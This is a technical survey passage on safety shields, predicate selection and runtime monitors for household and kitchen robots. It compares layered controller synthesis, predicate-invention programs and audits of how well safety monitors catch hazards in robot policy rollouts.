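Hierarchy helps because a robot in the middle of an empty room needs less precision than one beside a table. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids, or layers, over the same space. Layer 1 has the smallest cells, and each further layer doubles both the cell width and the time step. Wider cells need longer steps because a short step from a wide cell often ends in the same cell, and then the model doesn't show whether the robot ever leaves it.

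The algorithm keeps a working set of states that it hasn't yet ruled out, stored as layer-1 cells. At first, this set contains every cell that lies wholly inside the safe region. Each round then has four steps:

1. In the coarsest layer, the algorithm takes the cells that lie wholly inside the working set and computes where each action leads. It keeps a cell if at least one action leads only to cells inside the working set.
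2. In the next layer down, it computes new moves only for cells that the coarser layers haven't already covered, and applies the same test.
3. It continues in this way down to layer 1.
4. It combines everything it has kept into a new working set. If this equals the old one, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, a new round starts in the coarsest layer.

The method is "lazy" because it doesn't compute moves in the finer layers until it needs them. When the controller runs, it uses the coarsest cell available for the robot's current state.

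Returning to the coarsest layer in every round makes a large difference because it preserves coarse cells that would otherwise be ruled out. Suppose coarse cell A leads to coarse cell B, where the robot can stay safe only with precise steering. B fails the test in the coarse layer, but a finer layer keeps all the small cells inside it. In the next round, B still lies entirely inside the working set, so A also remains. An earlier multi-layered method finished the coarsest layer before starting any other. It would have ruled out B, then A, then any coarse cell that depended on A, and then had to cover them all with small cells.

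Hsu and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that moves in circles among obstacles, much like the satellite in the previous section. The new method was twice as fast and used the coarsest cells almost everywhere except near obstacles and along the boundary of the safe region. They also tested it on a voltage converter. The finest layer divides the converter's safe region into 800 × 800 = 640,000 cells, and the sixth layer divides it into 25 × 25 = 625. With six layers, the two coarsest covered most of the region. The method was much faster than SCOTS, a single-grid tool, when it used many layers and slightly slower when it used one.

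Extra layers eventually stop helping. In the converter, the earlier method found no safe cells in layers beyond the fourth, and the new one found none beyond the seventh.

The paper proves that the layered method finds at least as many safe states as the finest grid alone. The theorem doesn't cover how many actions remain available in those states, so a layered shield could cover the same region as a fine grid but be less permissive inside it. Coarse cells can permit fewer actions, as in a single grid, and here the robot must also hold each action for the longer time step.

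### Splitting blocks where values vary

Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026) apply a similar idea to probabilities and costs in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*. Their program, SHARP, finds the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal or the lowest expected cost. It divides the states into blocks, without ever merging them, and solves each block while holding the values of the states just outside it fixed. It then passes the new values to the neighbouring blocks and solves those again if their surroundings have changed enough. SHARP splits a block if the best and worst values within it differ by more than a threshold.

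The researchers compared SHARP with PRISM, an established program for probabilistic models, whose standard methods update all the states together.

| Model | States | PRISM | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with one wall, fewest steps | 1.05 million | 113 s | 65 s |
| Warehouse with one wall, highest probability | 1.05 million | 47 s | 39 s |
| Sixteen tasks in sequence | 788,000 | 296 s | 153 s |
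| Wireless network protocol | 97,000 | 0.05 s | 5.3 s |

SHARP gained most where each block depended little on the others, as in the sequence of tasks. In the network protocol, many blocks depend on the same variables, so SHARP had to pass values between them repeatedly and took about 100 times as long as PRISM. On the largest warehouses, SHARP used 17 to 20 gigabytes of memory, roughly three times as much as PRISM.

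SHARP achieved its best warehouse times by dividing the grid into 64 equal blocks and never splitting any of them, so refinement contributed nothing to those times. Similarly, an evenly divided grid worked better than targeted splitting for the hill-climbing car of Peper and colleagues. Refinement did help when the SHARP researchers deliberately used only nine blocks, with walls running through them, and limited the computation for each block. The error was then 21.6% without refinement and 0.04% once SHARP could split blocks deeply enough. Adaptive refinement seems most useful when the engineer has no good initial division.

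### What a coarse layer may ignore

Layers in a hierarchy can disagree, as when a coarse layer treats a cell as safe but part of that cell is unsafe in a finer layer. Hsu and colleagues prevent this with a condition on the sets that pass between layers. A coarse cell counts as safe only if every small cell inside it is still in the working set. In the other direction, all the small cells inside a safe coarse cell count as safe.

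This condition also prevents deadlock between layers. When the algorithm stops, every state in the working set lies in some cell with an action that leads only to other states in the set, so whichever layer takes over next has an action available. The robot never needs an action that several layers all allow, because only one layer controls it at a time.

*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, another 2018 paper on layered grids, also requires the models of successive layers to form a monotone sequence. Roughly, a coarser layer's model must include every outcome in a finer layer's model. The paper's implementation meets this condition by using bounds on how far apart two nearby states can drift.

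The SHARP experiments tested the effect of outdated information in parts of a model by varying how much the values around a block had to change before SHARP solved the block again. At every threshold up to 0.9976, the expected number of steps across the warehouse, about 2,557, was correct to within 0.00013. At 0.998 and above, the error jumped to almost a million steps, because the updates showing that the goal was reachable never spread to the blocks far from it. Splitting the blocks further didn't help.

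SHARP's error bound can also be too loose to be useful. For probabilities, the bound is (ε + η)/α, where ε is the error allowed within each block, η is the largest outdated difference between blocks, and α is the smallest chance per step that the robot reaches the goal or fails. In the warehouse tests, ε was 0.000001, η could be as large as 0.001, and α was 0.0005. The bound allows an error of about 2 in a probability, which can't exceed 1. The measured errors were tiny, but an engineer who needed a guarantee would have to choose a much smaller threshold for η, such as 0.000001, which gives a bound of 0.004.

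A coarse layer can also miss what happens between time steps. Hsu and colleagues guarantee safety at the moments when the controller chooses an action. With six layers, the interval between these moments is 32 times as long in the coarsest layer as in the finest. A robot moving at half a metre per second with a coarse step of two seconds travels a metre between checks, so it could cut across the edge of the zone around a person without near_person being true at either check. To rule this out, the engineer has to test every position along the robot's path, not only the one at the end of each step.

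The same objection applies to layers of propositions. Suppose the engineer wants to save computation by checking only near_person while the cup robot is alone, and adding filled_hot, cooled and lidded when somebody is near. On the trip in the first section, the robot fills the cup alone in the kitchen, so the automaton would never receive filled_hot and would miss the violation beside the sofa.

A program may skip a proposition at some step only if its value can't affect the automaton's next state, given the current state and the propositions already read. For the cup automaton, lidded meets this condition whenever nobody is near, so the engineer can switch off the lid detector then. The program must still read filled_hot in the state "not hot" and cooled in the state "hot", because each can change the automaton's state even in an empty room.

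## Experiments on selecting and inventing predicates

In the examples so far, the engineer already had suitable propositions for the cup robot. In practice, somebody has to pick them from candidates or invent them. Engineers can follow several rules for this, and some programs now invent predicates. Most experiments with such programs come from robot planning, where a program keeps a predicate if it helps the robot finish tasks. A predicate that only marks a danger may not help the robot do that.

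### Four rules applied to the cup robot

The simplest method is to track the propositions named in the written safety rule. For the cup rule, these are filled_hot, cooled, near_person and lidded. But this only passes the choice to whoever wrote the rule. If that person had written "never carry a cup near anybody", this method would produce the coarse vocabulary again.

A second rule adds a predicate when the same symbolic situation leads to both safe and harmful outcomes. The trips with cold water and hot tea are such a case in the coarse vocabulary, so the engineer looks for something that differs between them. The situation has to include the automaton's state as well as the letter, or the engineer would add predicates for differences that the automaton's state already records.

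The engineer can also drop any predicate whose removal changes no verdict, such as lamp_on. This is safe if the check covers every possible trip, but not if it covers only recorded ones. Suppose a log contains 1,000 trips without a violation. An automaton that accepts every trip gives the same verdicts on this log, so the engineer could drop all four propositions. The engineer also needs to remove predicates one at a time and repeat the check after each removal. If at_kettle can stand in for filled_hot, the engineer can drop either one but not both, because the automaton could then no longer track the tea.

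The fourth rule looks for the smallest set of predicates that separates the bad states from the good. Suppose the cup has a thermometer, and the engineer has recorded four moments:

| Moment | is_hot | near_person | lidded | red_mug | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tea beside somebody | yes | yes | no | yes | bad |
| Open tea, nobody near | yes | no | no | yes | good |
| Lidded tea beside somebody | yes | yes | yes | yes | good |
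| Open water beside somebody | no | yes | no | no | good |

The bad moment differs from the second row only in near_person and from the third only in lidded, so the set must contain both predicates. It differs from the last row in both is_hot and red_mug, so the set needs only one of these. This gives two smallest sets, one of which tracks the mug's colour instead of the temperature. One more safe example, with cold water in an open red mug near a person, would rule that set out.

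### Computing the smallest separating set

This last rule comes from the checking of digital circuits. Clarke, Gupta and colleagues, in *SAT based Abstraction-Refinement using ILP and Machine Learning Techniques*, start with a model that includes only a few of a circuit's variables. If the model contains a path to an error, a solver tests whether the circuit itself can follow that path. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious, and the path breaks off at an abstract state that merges two kinds of circuit state:

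- Dead-end states are ones that the circuit can reach along the path but from which it can't take the next step.
- Bad states are ones from which it could take the next step but which it can't reach along the path.

Suppose a household has no source of hot liquid and the cup robot's model leaves out temperature. The model then contains a path on which the robot fills a cup, reaches a person and scalds them. Adding temperature to the model removes this path by separating the dead-end state (cold water beside the person) from the bad state (hot tea beside the person).

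Clarke and colleagues turn the choice of variables into an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each omitted variable i gets an unknown vᵢ, which is 1 if the refined model includes the variable and 0 if not. The program minimises the sum of the vᵢ. For every pair of a dead-end state s and a bad state t, it requires

Σ vᵢ ≥ 1, summed over the variables in which s and t differ.

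The paper's example has four variables, with dead-end states 0101 and 1110 and bad states 1111 and 0001. State 0101 differs from 0001 only in the second variable, and 1110 differs from 1111 only in the fourth, so the second and fourth variables are both necessary. States 0101 and 1111 agree on those two variables, so separating them also requires the first or the third. The smallest set that separates the dead-end states from the bad states therefore has three variables.

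Finding the smallest separating set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. *A Probabilistic Learning Approach for Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by He, Song and colleagues, states this result, but its printed proof has the reduction backwards. It turns the separation problem into set cover, a known NP-hard problem that asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list, which shows only that separation is no harder than set cover.

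Set cover also reduces to separation. Given a set-cover problem, the reduction creates one variable for each set, a single dead-end state in which every variable is 0, and one bad state for each element. In each bad state, a variable is 1 if its set contains that element and 0 otherwise. A variable therefore separates the dead-end state from a bad state exactly when its set contains the corresponding element. The smallest separating set of variables gives the smallest cover, so separation is at least as hard as set cover. This hardness matters for circuits with hundreds of variables, but much less for a robot with twenty candidate predicates, which have only about a million subsets.

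Clarke and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation. They train a decision tree, a branching series of tests, to tell dead-end states from bad ones, and then add every variable used in the tree. The resulting set may not be the smallest possible. Both methods work on samples, because a realistic circuit has too many states to list. An improved sampling method uses a solver to find a dead-end state and a bad state that agree on every variable chosen so far, adds the pair to the samples and trains the tree again. When no such pair exists, the set separates every dead-end state from every bad state, including those that were never sampled.

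On one circuit, ordinary checking took 2,832 seconds. The integer program took 33 seconds and finished with 10 variables in the model, while the decision tree with improved sampling took 25 seconds and needed only 7, so good examples mattered more here than exact minimisation. On another circuit, however, the tree took 15,120 seconds with improved sampling and 85 with ordinary sampling.

### Adding a predicate when predictions fail

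Robot planners use predicates to describe what each skill needs and does. For pouring, a precondition might be that the robot holds the jug, and an effect that the cup is full. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, present a program that learns such descriptions from images, starting with no predicates at all. It runs the robot's skills, records whether each run succeeds, and looks for two kinds of inconsistency:

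1. One run of a skill succeeded and another failed, but the current preconditions predict success for both.
2. A successful run and a failed run of the same skill produced the same symbolic change.

When either inconsistency occurs, SkillWrapper prompts a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, for a predicate that distinguishes the two runs. The experiments used GPT-5 both to propose predicates and to evaluate whether each was true in an image. Suppose the cup robot can pour into an open cup but fails when the lid is on. If the vocabulary lacks lidded, these two runs are inconsistent in the first way. SkillWrapper might then invent lidded, but only because the lid affects pouring, not because it helps prevent burns.

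The program tests each proposed predicate on all the recorded runs. The preconditions learned with it should allow every successful run and exclude every failed one, and the effects must meet a similar test. The program keeps the predicate if its score passes a threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that once no inconsistent pair remains, the model agrees with every recorded run, but the theorem doesn't cover situations the robot has never tried.

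The SkillWrapper experiments used a simulated kitchen with five skills and six objects. Of the 50 problems, 20 were easy, 20 were hard and 10 were impossible. A method got an impossible problem right by returning no plan.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill descriptions written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without scoring of which skills to try | 76% | 24% | 80% |
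| The simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Foundation model picks each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| Foundation model invents predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

Because the other steps were the same, the comparison with batch invention shows the value of asking for a predicate only when two runs conflict. A high score in the final column doesn't by itself show that the program learned well. With random exploration (last row), it learned so little that it almost never found a plan, which gave it a perfect score on the impossible problems. A shield that blocks every action would likewise have a perfect safety record.

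The simulator's own predicates describe every simulated state exactly, yet they did badly on hard and impossible problems. One likely reason is that the program learns preconditions as lists of predicates that must be true, so a condition such as "nothing is on top of the lettuce" needs its own predicate, even if the other predicates imply it.

On a physical robot arm, SkillWrapper solved 77% of the problems in its training scenes but recognised only 67% of the impossible ones and produced plans for the rest. With the expert's descriptions, the figures were 67% and 47%. These results come from three runs with five problems of each kind. On a second robot, with two arms and several ways to get permanently stuck, SkillWrapper overtook all the baselines within five rounds of learning.

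Yang and colleagues observe that failed preconditions prompted most of the new predicates, because an effect usually matters only if another skill depends on it. The second test is needed for final steps such as spreading peanut butter, which no later skill relies on. A burn is similar, because the robot can carry on with its next task even if somebody's arm is scalded.

### Keeping predicates that help the planner

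A program that proposes many predicates also needs a way to choose among them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, use a score that goes back to a 2023 paper on predicate invention by Silver and colleagues. To score a set of predicates, the program learns descriptions of the robot's actions and uses them to plan the training tasks. The score is better if the plans match the demonstrated ones and the planner examines fewer symbolic states.

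The search is greedy. It starts with no learned predicates, and at each step it tries every candidate and adds the one that improves the score most. It stops when no single addition helps, so it can miss two predicates that are useful only together.

Wang and colleagues' UniPred generates candidate predicates in a loop between a language model and a learning algorithm. The language model proposes whether each action makes a predicate true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. For example, putting a lid on a cup makes "lidded" true, and carrying the cup leaves it unchanged. The learning algorithm then trains a neural classifier to match this pattern in the demonstrations, so nobody has to label the images. If no classifier fits well, the language model receives a poor score and revises its proposal.

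The researchers compared UniPred with IVNTR, an earlier program that searches for the patterns without a language model. Both are for bilevel planning, in which a symbolic planner chooses the steps and a second procedure fills in details such as where to grasp an object. The test tasks had either more objects than the training tasks or new arrangements of objects.

| Domain | UniPred, success | UniPred, learning time | IVNTR, success | IVNTR, learning time |
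|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites collecting data | 95% | 20 min | 94% | 85 min |
| Building block towers | 82% | 68 min | 73% | 216 min |
| Matching tools to fasteners | 100% | 196 min | 100% | 753 min |
| Packing boxes | 100% | 61 min | 0% | – |
| Cleaning a table | 93% | 13 min | 0% | – |

Two neural networks trained to imitate the demonstrations directly did much worse. The better one reached 39% on the new block tasks, 12% on the satellite tasks and 0% elsewhere.

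IVNTR scored 0% because the robot may wipe the table only when no toys are on it, and no single action has a consistent effect on that condition. Picking up a toy makes it true only if that toy was the last. UniPred calculates predicates like this, which depend on all the toys together, from simpler ones after each planned step. When Wang and colleagues removed this feature, UniPred also fell to 0% on table cleaning, and when they added it to IVNTR, IVNTR rose to 92%. Safety rules often need such predicates. For instance, near_person is true if *any* person is close to the cup.

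Other ablations, each removing one part of the program, show what the language model contributes. When the model wrote the symbolic description once, with no further learning loop, average success on new tasks in four domains fell from 94% to 25%. Removing the names of the actions and known predicates from its prompts hardly changed success but made learning take more than three times as long. The model's knowledge of word meanings therefore sped up the search, but whether the result worked depended on the demonstrations.

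In the satellite domain, success approached 100% once UniPred could accept four basic predicates, and allowing more only made learning take longer. Four were therefore enough for planning, but the experiment could not test whether a fifth would have marked a danger.

In tests with real images, success at planning also depended heavily on accurate labels. UniPred found correct plans for 92% of new table-cleaning tasks and 98% of new tasks in which a robot had to retrieve objects from clutter. Another method, Pix2Pred, found them for only 33% and 18%, even when the researchers gave it the right predicates, because the model that labelled the images made too many mistakes. When they also gave it some correct labels, it reached 73% and 87%. After training on artificially varied images, UniPred's classifier for "hand empty" was right in 88% of images with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. A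 shield that relied on it would read a wrong letter in about one of every eight such images.

### Changes that the robot doesn't cause

UniPred's training method assumes that a predicate changes only when one of the robot's actions changes it. But people walk up to the robot on their own, and tea cools while the robot does something else. No pattern of action effects would fit near_person or cooled, so UniPred would probably reject both, and these two predicates make up half of the finer cup vocabulary.

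The program in *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns processes that run by themselves once certain conditions hold, such as water heating on a burner, and how long they take. A language model proposes predicates from recorded runs, and the program turns them into short tests in code. It then adds predicates greedily, weighing how well the resulting model explains the runs against the number of predicates.

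After a successful run, the program prompts the language model for subgoals and for conditions that must hold to prevent failure, even if no failure occurred in that run. After a failed run, it prompts for blocking conditions, which are properties that make the goal unreachable, such as a domino too heavy to topple. Prompting after failed runs is the closest any of these methods comes to learning from a missed danger. But in the experiments, the program collected candidates only once, from the first demonstrations, so later failures could affect which candidates it kept but could not add any.

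Both prompts also forbid new predicates based on distance and list "near" as an example to avoid. The program could therefore propose is_hot for the cup robot, but someone would have to supply near_person.

Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator in five simulated domains. It trained on one or two tasks in each and then attempted 50 new ones with more objects or harder goals. The table lists the predicates in the paper's example models and the average success rates.

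| Domain | Predicates added | ExoPredicator | Hand-designed model | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling cups with coffee | jug is filled | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Watering plants | colours match | 93% | 92% | 0% |
| Boiling water | jug is full, jug is hot, not spilling | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| Toppling dominoes | not immovable | 99% | 97% | 62% |
| Moving a ball with fans | direction a fan faces | 97% | 97% | 0% |

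The 62% for dominoes without learning also reflects credit for finding no plan, because some domino tasks were impossible and the untrained program declared most tasks unsolvable.

Two of the baselines did worse. One was a reinforcement-learning method that used about 1,000 times as many interactions. The other was VisualPredicator, an earlier program that received all the necessary predicates in advance but modeled background changes as effects of the robot waiting. Performance also fell when the researchers removed either the language model's suggestions for the conditions of each process or the statistical scoring of those suggestions. Without the suggestions, a single process could have up to 2^50 possible sets of conditions.

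Spilling is a hazard in the boiling domain, and it happens when the tap runs with no jug underneath or into a jug that is already full. ExoPredicator learned the first cause but not the second, because the program assumes that each effect has at most one background cause. It had predicates for the tap, the jug's position, a full jug and spilling, so an engineer who checked only the list of predicates would have found nothing missing. A single predicate that covered both cases would have solved the problem, and the hand-designed model includes one, but the prompts forbid predicates that combine others with "and" or "or".

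### How a planning score treats a rare hazard

In ExoPredicator, "not spilling" was worth keeping because a spill made the task fail, but many hazards don't affect whether the task succeeds. Suppose the cup robot's goal is only that the drink reaches the person. A planner with neither is_hot nor lidded finds a three-step plan: fill the cup, carry it and hand it over. Adding the two predicates and a rule about lids makes the plan for tea one step longer and gives the planner more to search. A score that rewards quick planning and plans that match the demonstrations won't favor keeping either predicate unless the demonstrations include that extra step.

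Careful demonstrations can change this. If the demonstrator puts a lid on hot drinks but not on cold ones, a planner without is_hot can't reproduce both kinds of plan, so keeping the predicate improves the score. UniPred's table-cleaning robot similarly learned to clear the toys before wiping, because every demonstration did so to avoid sweeping them away. But if the demonstrator puts a lid on every cup, the planner can reproduce the plans without is_hot. And if nobody was nearby during the demonstrations, the plans contain no information about the danger.

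The engineer could instead count every scald as a failed delivery. SkillWrapper's first test would then detect the conflict between a scald and a successful delivery with the same symbolic description, which is the second of the four rules for the cup. The new predicate would still have to pass the scoring step. Suppose two of 1,000 recorded deliveries ended in a scald. A model that always predicts success is right 99.8% of the time, so even a perfect predicate can add only 0.2 percentage points. If the predicate's classifier is wrong in 1% of deliveries, it could add about ten false predictions while removing two. Dropping the predicate would then improve a score that weighs all deliveries equally.

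SkillWrapper has another step that could remove rare hazards. When it learns the effects of a skill, it discards small groups of runs with unusual effects as noise. This makes sense when the foundation model occasionally misreads an image. But if the engineer counts a delivery as successful whenever the drink arrives, two deliveries that also caused a burn would look like noise.

### Scoring predicates by the hazards they separate

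None of these three planning programs scores a predicate by how well it separates dangerous situations from harmless ones. The integer program of Clarke and colleagues comes close to this, and it treats rare cases very differently. With two bad moments and 998 good ones, it has 2 × 998 = 1,996 constraints, one for each pair. It must satisfy all of them, so a thousand more uneventful trips can't outweigh a single burn. For the same reason, a single mislabelled moment can force an irrelevant predicate into the vocabulary.

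The engineer also has to label trips by their danger as well as their outcome. Suppose eighteen other open cups of hot tea reached people without an accident. If the engineer labels those trips good, they may match the two bad ones on every candidate predicate, and then no set of predicates can separate good trips from bad. Labelling all twenty bad solves this, but someone has to recognise the eighteen as near misses.

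Other work on verification extends separation to predicates that nobody has listed. Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl (2022) learn decision trees that prove a program can't reach a bad state. They construct regions that cover the good sample states and exclude the bad ones, then use the constraints that define these regions as new numerical tests for the tree. Applied to measurements of a cup, such a method might find the temperature at which tea stops being dangerous. Yavuz (2017), in *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement*, derives a new predicate from the point where a spurious counterexample stops matching what the program can actually do. The number of solver queries needed to build the refined model can grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

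These two methods need a formal model of the system, which a household robot's designers may not have. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically ‘Verifying’ Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, instead learn the model from logs and refine it against a given safety property. They assume the logs capture enough of the system's behaviour. That is a strong assumption for burns, because an engineer can't collect examples of them the way SkillWrapper collects failed attempts at stacking. Those examples would have to come mostly from simulation or accident records.

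An engineer could use both kinds of score in sequence. UniPred's greedy search already includes some fixed predicates in every set it evaluates, namely those that define the goal and those that never change during a task. The engineer could choose the hazard predicates by separation, add them to this fixed group, and use the planning score only to choose among the rest.

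## Audits of monitors running on robot policies

An engineer can test a chosen vocabulary by running its monitors on robots and checking their output. Most robots in these tests run policies, which here are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One attempt at a task is called a rollout.

### Rules about properties instead of objects

The most detailed audit comes from *SafeManip*, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues that supplied the grasp rule in the first section. It has ten rule templates for kitchen robots in eight categories, drawn from US guidance about workplace hazards and food hygiene, and it runs twenty rules.

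| Category | Templates, in words | Rules that run |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and contact | Avoid unsafe contact | 1 |
| Grasp stability | Keep a grasp stable until release | 2 |
| Release stability | A released object comes to rest | 1 |
| Cross-contamination | After touching raw food, touch nothing clean until sanitised | 1 |
| Action onset | Start a skill only when its preconditions hold | 8 |
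| Mechanisms | If a door or drawer hits something, back off | 2 |
| Containment | Poured or moved contents end up in the receiver | 2 |
| Enclosures and access | Put nothing into an occupied microwave; reach in only when the door is fully open; let go only once the object is inside | 3 |

The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of naming objects. A catalogue called ManipVerse links 262 entities (220 kinds of object and 42 kinds of fixture) to 60 properties. A rule about pairs of named entities could need up to 262 × 262 = 68,644 propositions, whereas all twenty rules together use 52. The existing rules also cover a new object once it has the right properties. But if a property is missing, the rules that depend on it don't apply to the object, and there is no warning. For example, if nobody has marked a new kind of sausage as raw, the contamination rule never applies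 to it.

Fifty-two propositions allow about 4.5 quadrillion letters. But each rule has its own automaton, which reads only the few propositions in that rule, and the automata run in parallel.

Most of the templates misfire on recorded motion, so the rules that run are more complex. Taken literally, the grasp template requires a release, so it counts a violation when a rollout ends with the robot still holding the object. It can also accept an object that slips out of a closing gripper, because the fall looks like a release in the signals. Huang and colleagues therefore split the template into two rules. One requires the object to stay fixed relative to the gripper while the robot holds it. The other requires every grasp to end in a deliberate release, with the gripper opening or the object already supported. This second rule needs an extra proposition, "the object has left the gripper", because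 the contact signal sometimes drops out for a single frame while the robot still has a firm hold.

A proposition can also be useless in a particular setting. The kitchen simulator has no washing skill, so "sanitised" is always false, and the contamination rule becomes a ban on touching anything clean for the rest of the rollout. Many tasks also begin with raw food on boards and plates. The researchers therefore treat contamination as a feature of the benchmark rather than a failing of the policy. They also leave hygiene out of the preconditions for placing and pouring to avoid counting the same hazard twice.

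### What the monitors recorded

Seven policies attempted 40 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and five of them also attempted 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 26,500 rollouts. Between 29% and 42% of each policy's kitchen rollouts broke at least one rule, compared with 3% to 27% of its tabletop rollouts.

A policy that does little has few chances to break a rule, so Huang and colleagues also divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. On this measure, failed rollouts were 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones, but every policy's successful rollouts included some violations. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful rollouts were riskier than average, with about 0.10 violations per time a rule applied, against 0.06 for all rollouts. A benchmark that recorded only whether the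 food reached the plate would not have shown this.

The choice of rules affects these totals. Six of the twenty rules never applied to the tabletop tasks, which include no tap, push button or raw food. The low violation rate on those tasks is therefore not evidence that the policies handle raw food safely.

An overall violation rate can also hide changes in how often a policy breaks rules that rarely apply. The researchers compared three published versions of one model, GR00T N1.5, that differed only in their training. Their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but their overall violation rates stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 per occasion. From the least to the most capable version, the rate of grasp-stability violations fell from 0.044 to 0.025, while the rate of containment violations rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The overall rate stayed flat partly because contact and action-onset rules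 accounted for 88% of the occasions, and their violation rates were about the same in all three versions. Engineers comparing policies should therefore look at each category separately.

### Checking the monitor against human judgement

To test for false alarms, Huang and colleagues ran the monitors on recordings of people steering the robots successfully through the tasks. Frequent alarms on these recordings would probably be noise. The monitors found violations in 0.73% of checks on the kitchen demonstrations, compared with 6.6% for the policies. On the tabletop tasks, the rates were 0.10% for the demonstrations and 0.8% for the policies.

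A human reviewer then checked all 81 violations the monitor reported in the demonstrations, plus 19 cases where it found a rule satisfied, and confirmed all 100 verdicts. This is strong evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms on human demonstrations. However, the reviewer could see the monitor's verdict and a timeline of each predicate while judging, which makes agreement more likely than in a blind test.

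The evidence about missed violations is much weaker. The violation rates imply roughly 18,000 checks, so the audit's 19 satisfied cases are about one in a thousand. If the monitor had wrongly passed 1% of the satisfied cases, it would have missed about 180 violations, more than twice as many as it found. A random sample of 19 would still have had an 83% chance of containing none of them.

The audit also couldn't reveal a hazard outside the twenty rules, because the reviewer judged only whether the monitor had applied a rule correctly. A robot that held an open cup of scalding tea beside somebody's arm, without touching anything it shouldn't, could satisfy every rule. To find such gaps, reviewers would have to watch whole rollouts without the monitor's output, note anything dangerous, and then check which of those dangers no predicate covered.

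*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for robot controllers. Its intervention rate was no more than 0.5% in any task, which suggests few false alarms. But the safety layer itself logged the violations in the main tests, and only a pouring experiment used an independent check of the outcome.

### Moving the thresholds

Huang and colleagues also varied seven numerical thresholds one at a time and compared the new verdicts with the 100 that the reviewer had confirmed. Varying six of the thresholds made no difference anywhere in the range they tried. The exception was the tolerance for forbidden contact, which sets how long the robot may touch something before the touch counts. Raising it from the default of 20 frames (one second) to 40 frames reduced agreement with the reviewer from 100% to 75%.

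A longer tolerance can only remove violations, so the 25 lost agreements must all be real violations that the monitor no longer reported, almost a third of the 81. The test is less informative about shorter tolerances, which can only add violations, because an added violation could contradict the reviewer only in the 19 satisfied cases. Agreement stayed at 100% for shorter tolerances, but they might still raise false alarms elsewhere.

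When the researchers set the threshold for whether an object is stable, they found that noise lasted one or two frames and every real period of stability lasted at least seven. They required five frames, but any number from three to seven would have separated the two groups. Contact lengths had no such gap, so any tolerance treats some very similar touches differently, which may be why the contact threshold matters. They set it at 20 frames because about 90% of the contacts they measured were no longer than that. An engineer can look for a gap of this kind before choosing where a predicate becomes true, and expect the choice to matter if there isn't one.

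The six harmless thresholds may matter more for policies than for people, because the sweep used demonstrations and a clumsy policy probably produces more borderline grasps and releases than a skilled operator does. The sweep also varied only the point at which each predicate becomes true, without adding or removing predicates. For instance, the contact rule ignores force, so a gentle two-second touch counts as a violation but a hard half-second blow doesn't, and only a new predicate could reverse this.

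All these results come from monitors that read exact contacts, positions, speeds and joint angles from the simulator, while a household robot would have to estimate them from cameras and touch sensors. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes monitors that compute their predicates from the numerical codes a pretrained network assigns to images. The threshold that agreed best with the true state overall was not the one that guaranteed few missed events. An engineer working with real sensors has to choose between these aims, even when the predicate's meaning is clear.

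### Hazards that a collision detector can't see

Two rollouts can match in every letter of a collision vocabulary even though only one is dangerous. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs. The robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a hob, for example, or inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The motion is nearly the same in both versions of a pair, so propositions about grasping and collisions alone can't separate them. An automaton that reads only those propositions can't separate them either, by the proof about histories with the same letters.

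The 51 scenarios cover seven kinds of hazard: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. The danger usually depends on a combination of properties. Handing over a knife may be fine, and so may handing something to a baby, but handing a knife to a baby is dangerous, so a rule needs predicates for both the object and the recipient. Similarly, throwing things into a bin is harmless unless one of them is something like a wallet.

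Policies trained only on safe examples often carried out the dangerous versions of the tasks too. On a physical robot arm, with stand-ins such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby, a policy called π₀ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed over the safe object in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%, and a collision monitor would not have flagged either handover.

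Chen and colleagues also show that a single extra predicate can reverse a comparison. They recorded whether a robot completed the dangerous act and, separately, whether it reached a "commit" stage just before the harm. When the task was to insert something into a power socket, the NORA policy completed the act in 34% of rollouts and VLA-Adapter in 36%, which makes NORA look slightly safer. But NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of rollouts and VLA-Adapter in 46%, so NORA was more likely to attempt the act but worse at finishing it.

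A vocabulary that covers only collisions also misses heat and force. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 categories of risk, five of which are physical: force, heat, clearance from obstacles, distance between the robot's two arms, and the order of actions. The other eight concern misleading instructions and degraded images. These don't necessarily call for new propositions, because they describe why a robot might act dangerously, not the danger itself. However, glare that confuses the policy could also confuse a monitor that relies on the same camera.

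For each physical category, the monitor computes a safety margin q. For heat, q is the distance to the hot region minus the smallest safe distance. With a warning threshold ε, the monitor distinguishes three levels:

- safe, if q ≥ ε;
- warning, if 0 ≤ q < ε;
- violation, if q < 0.

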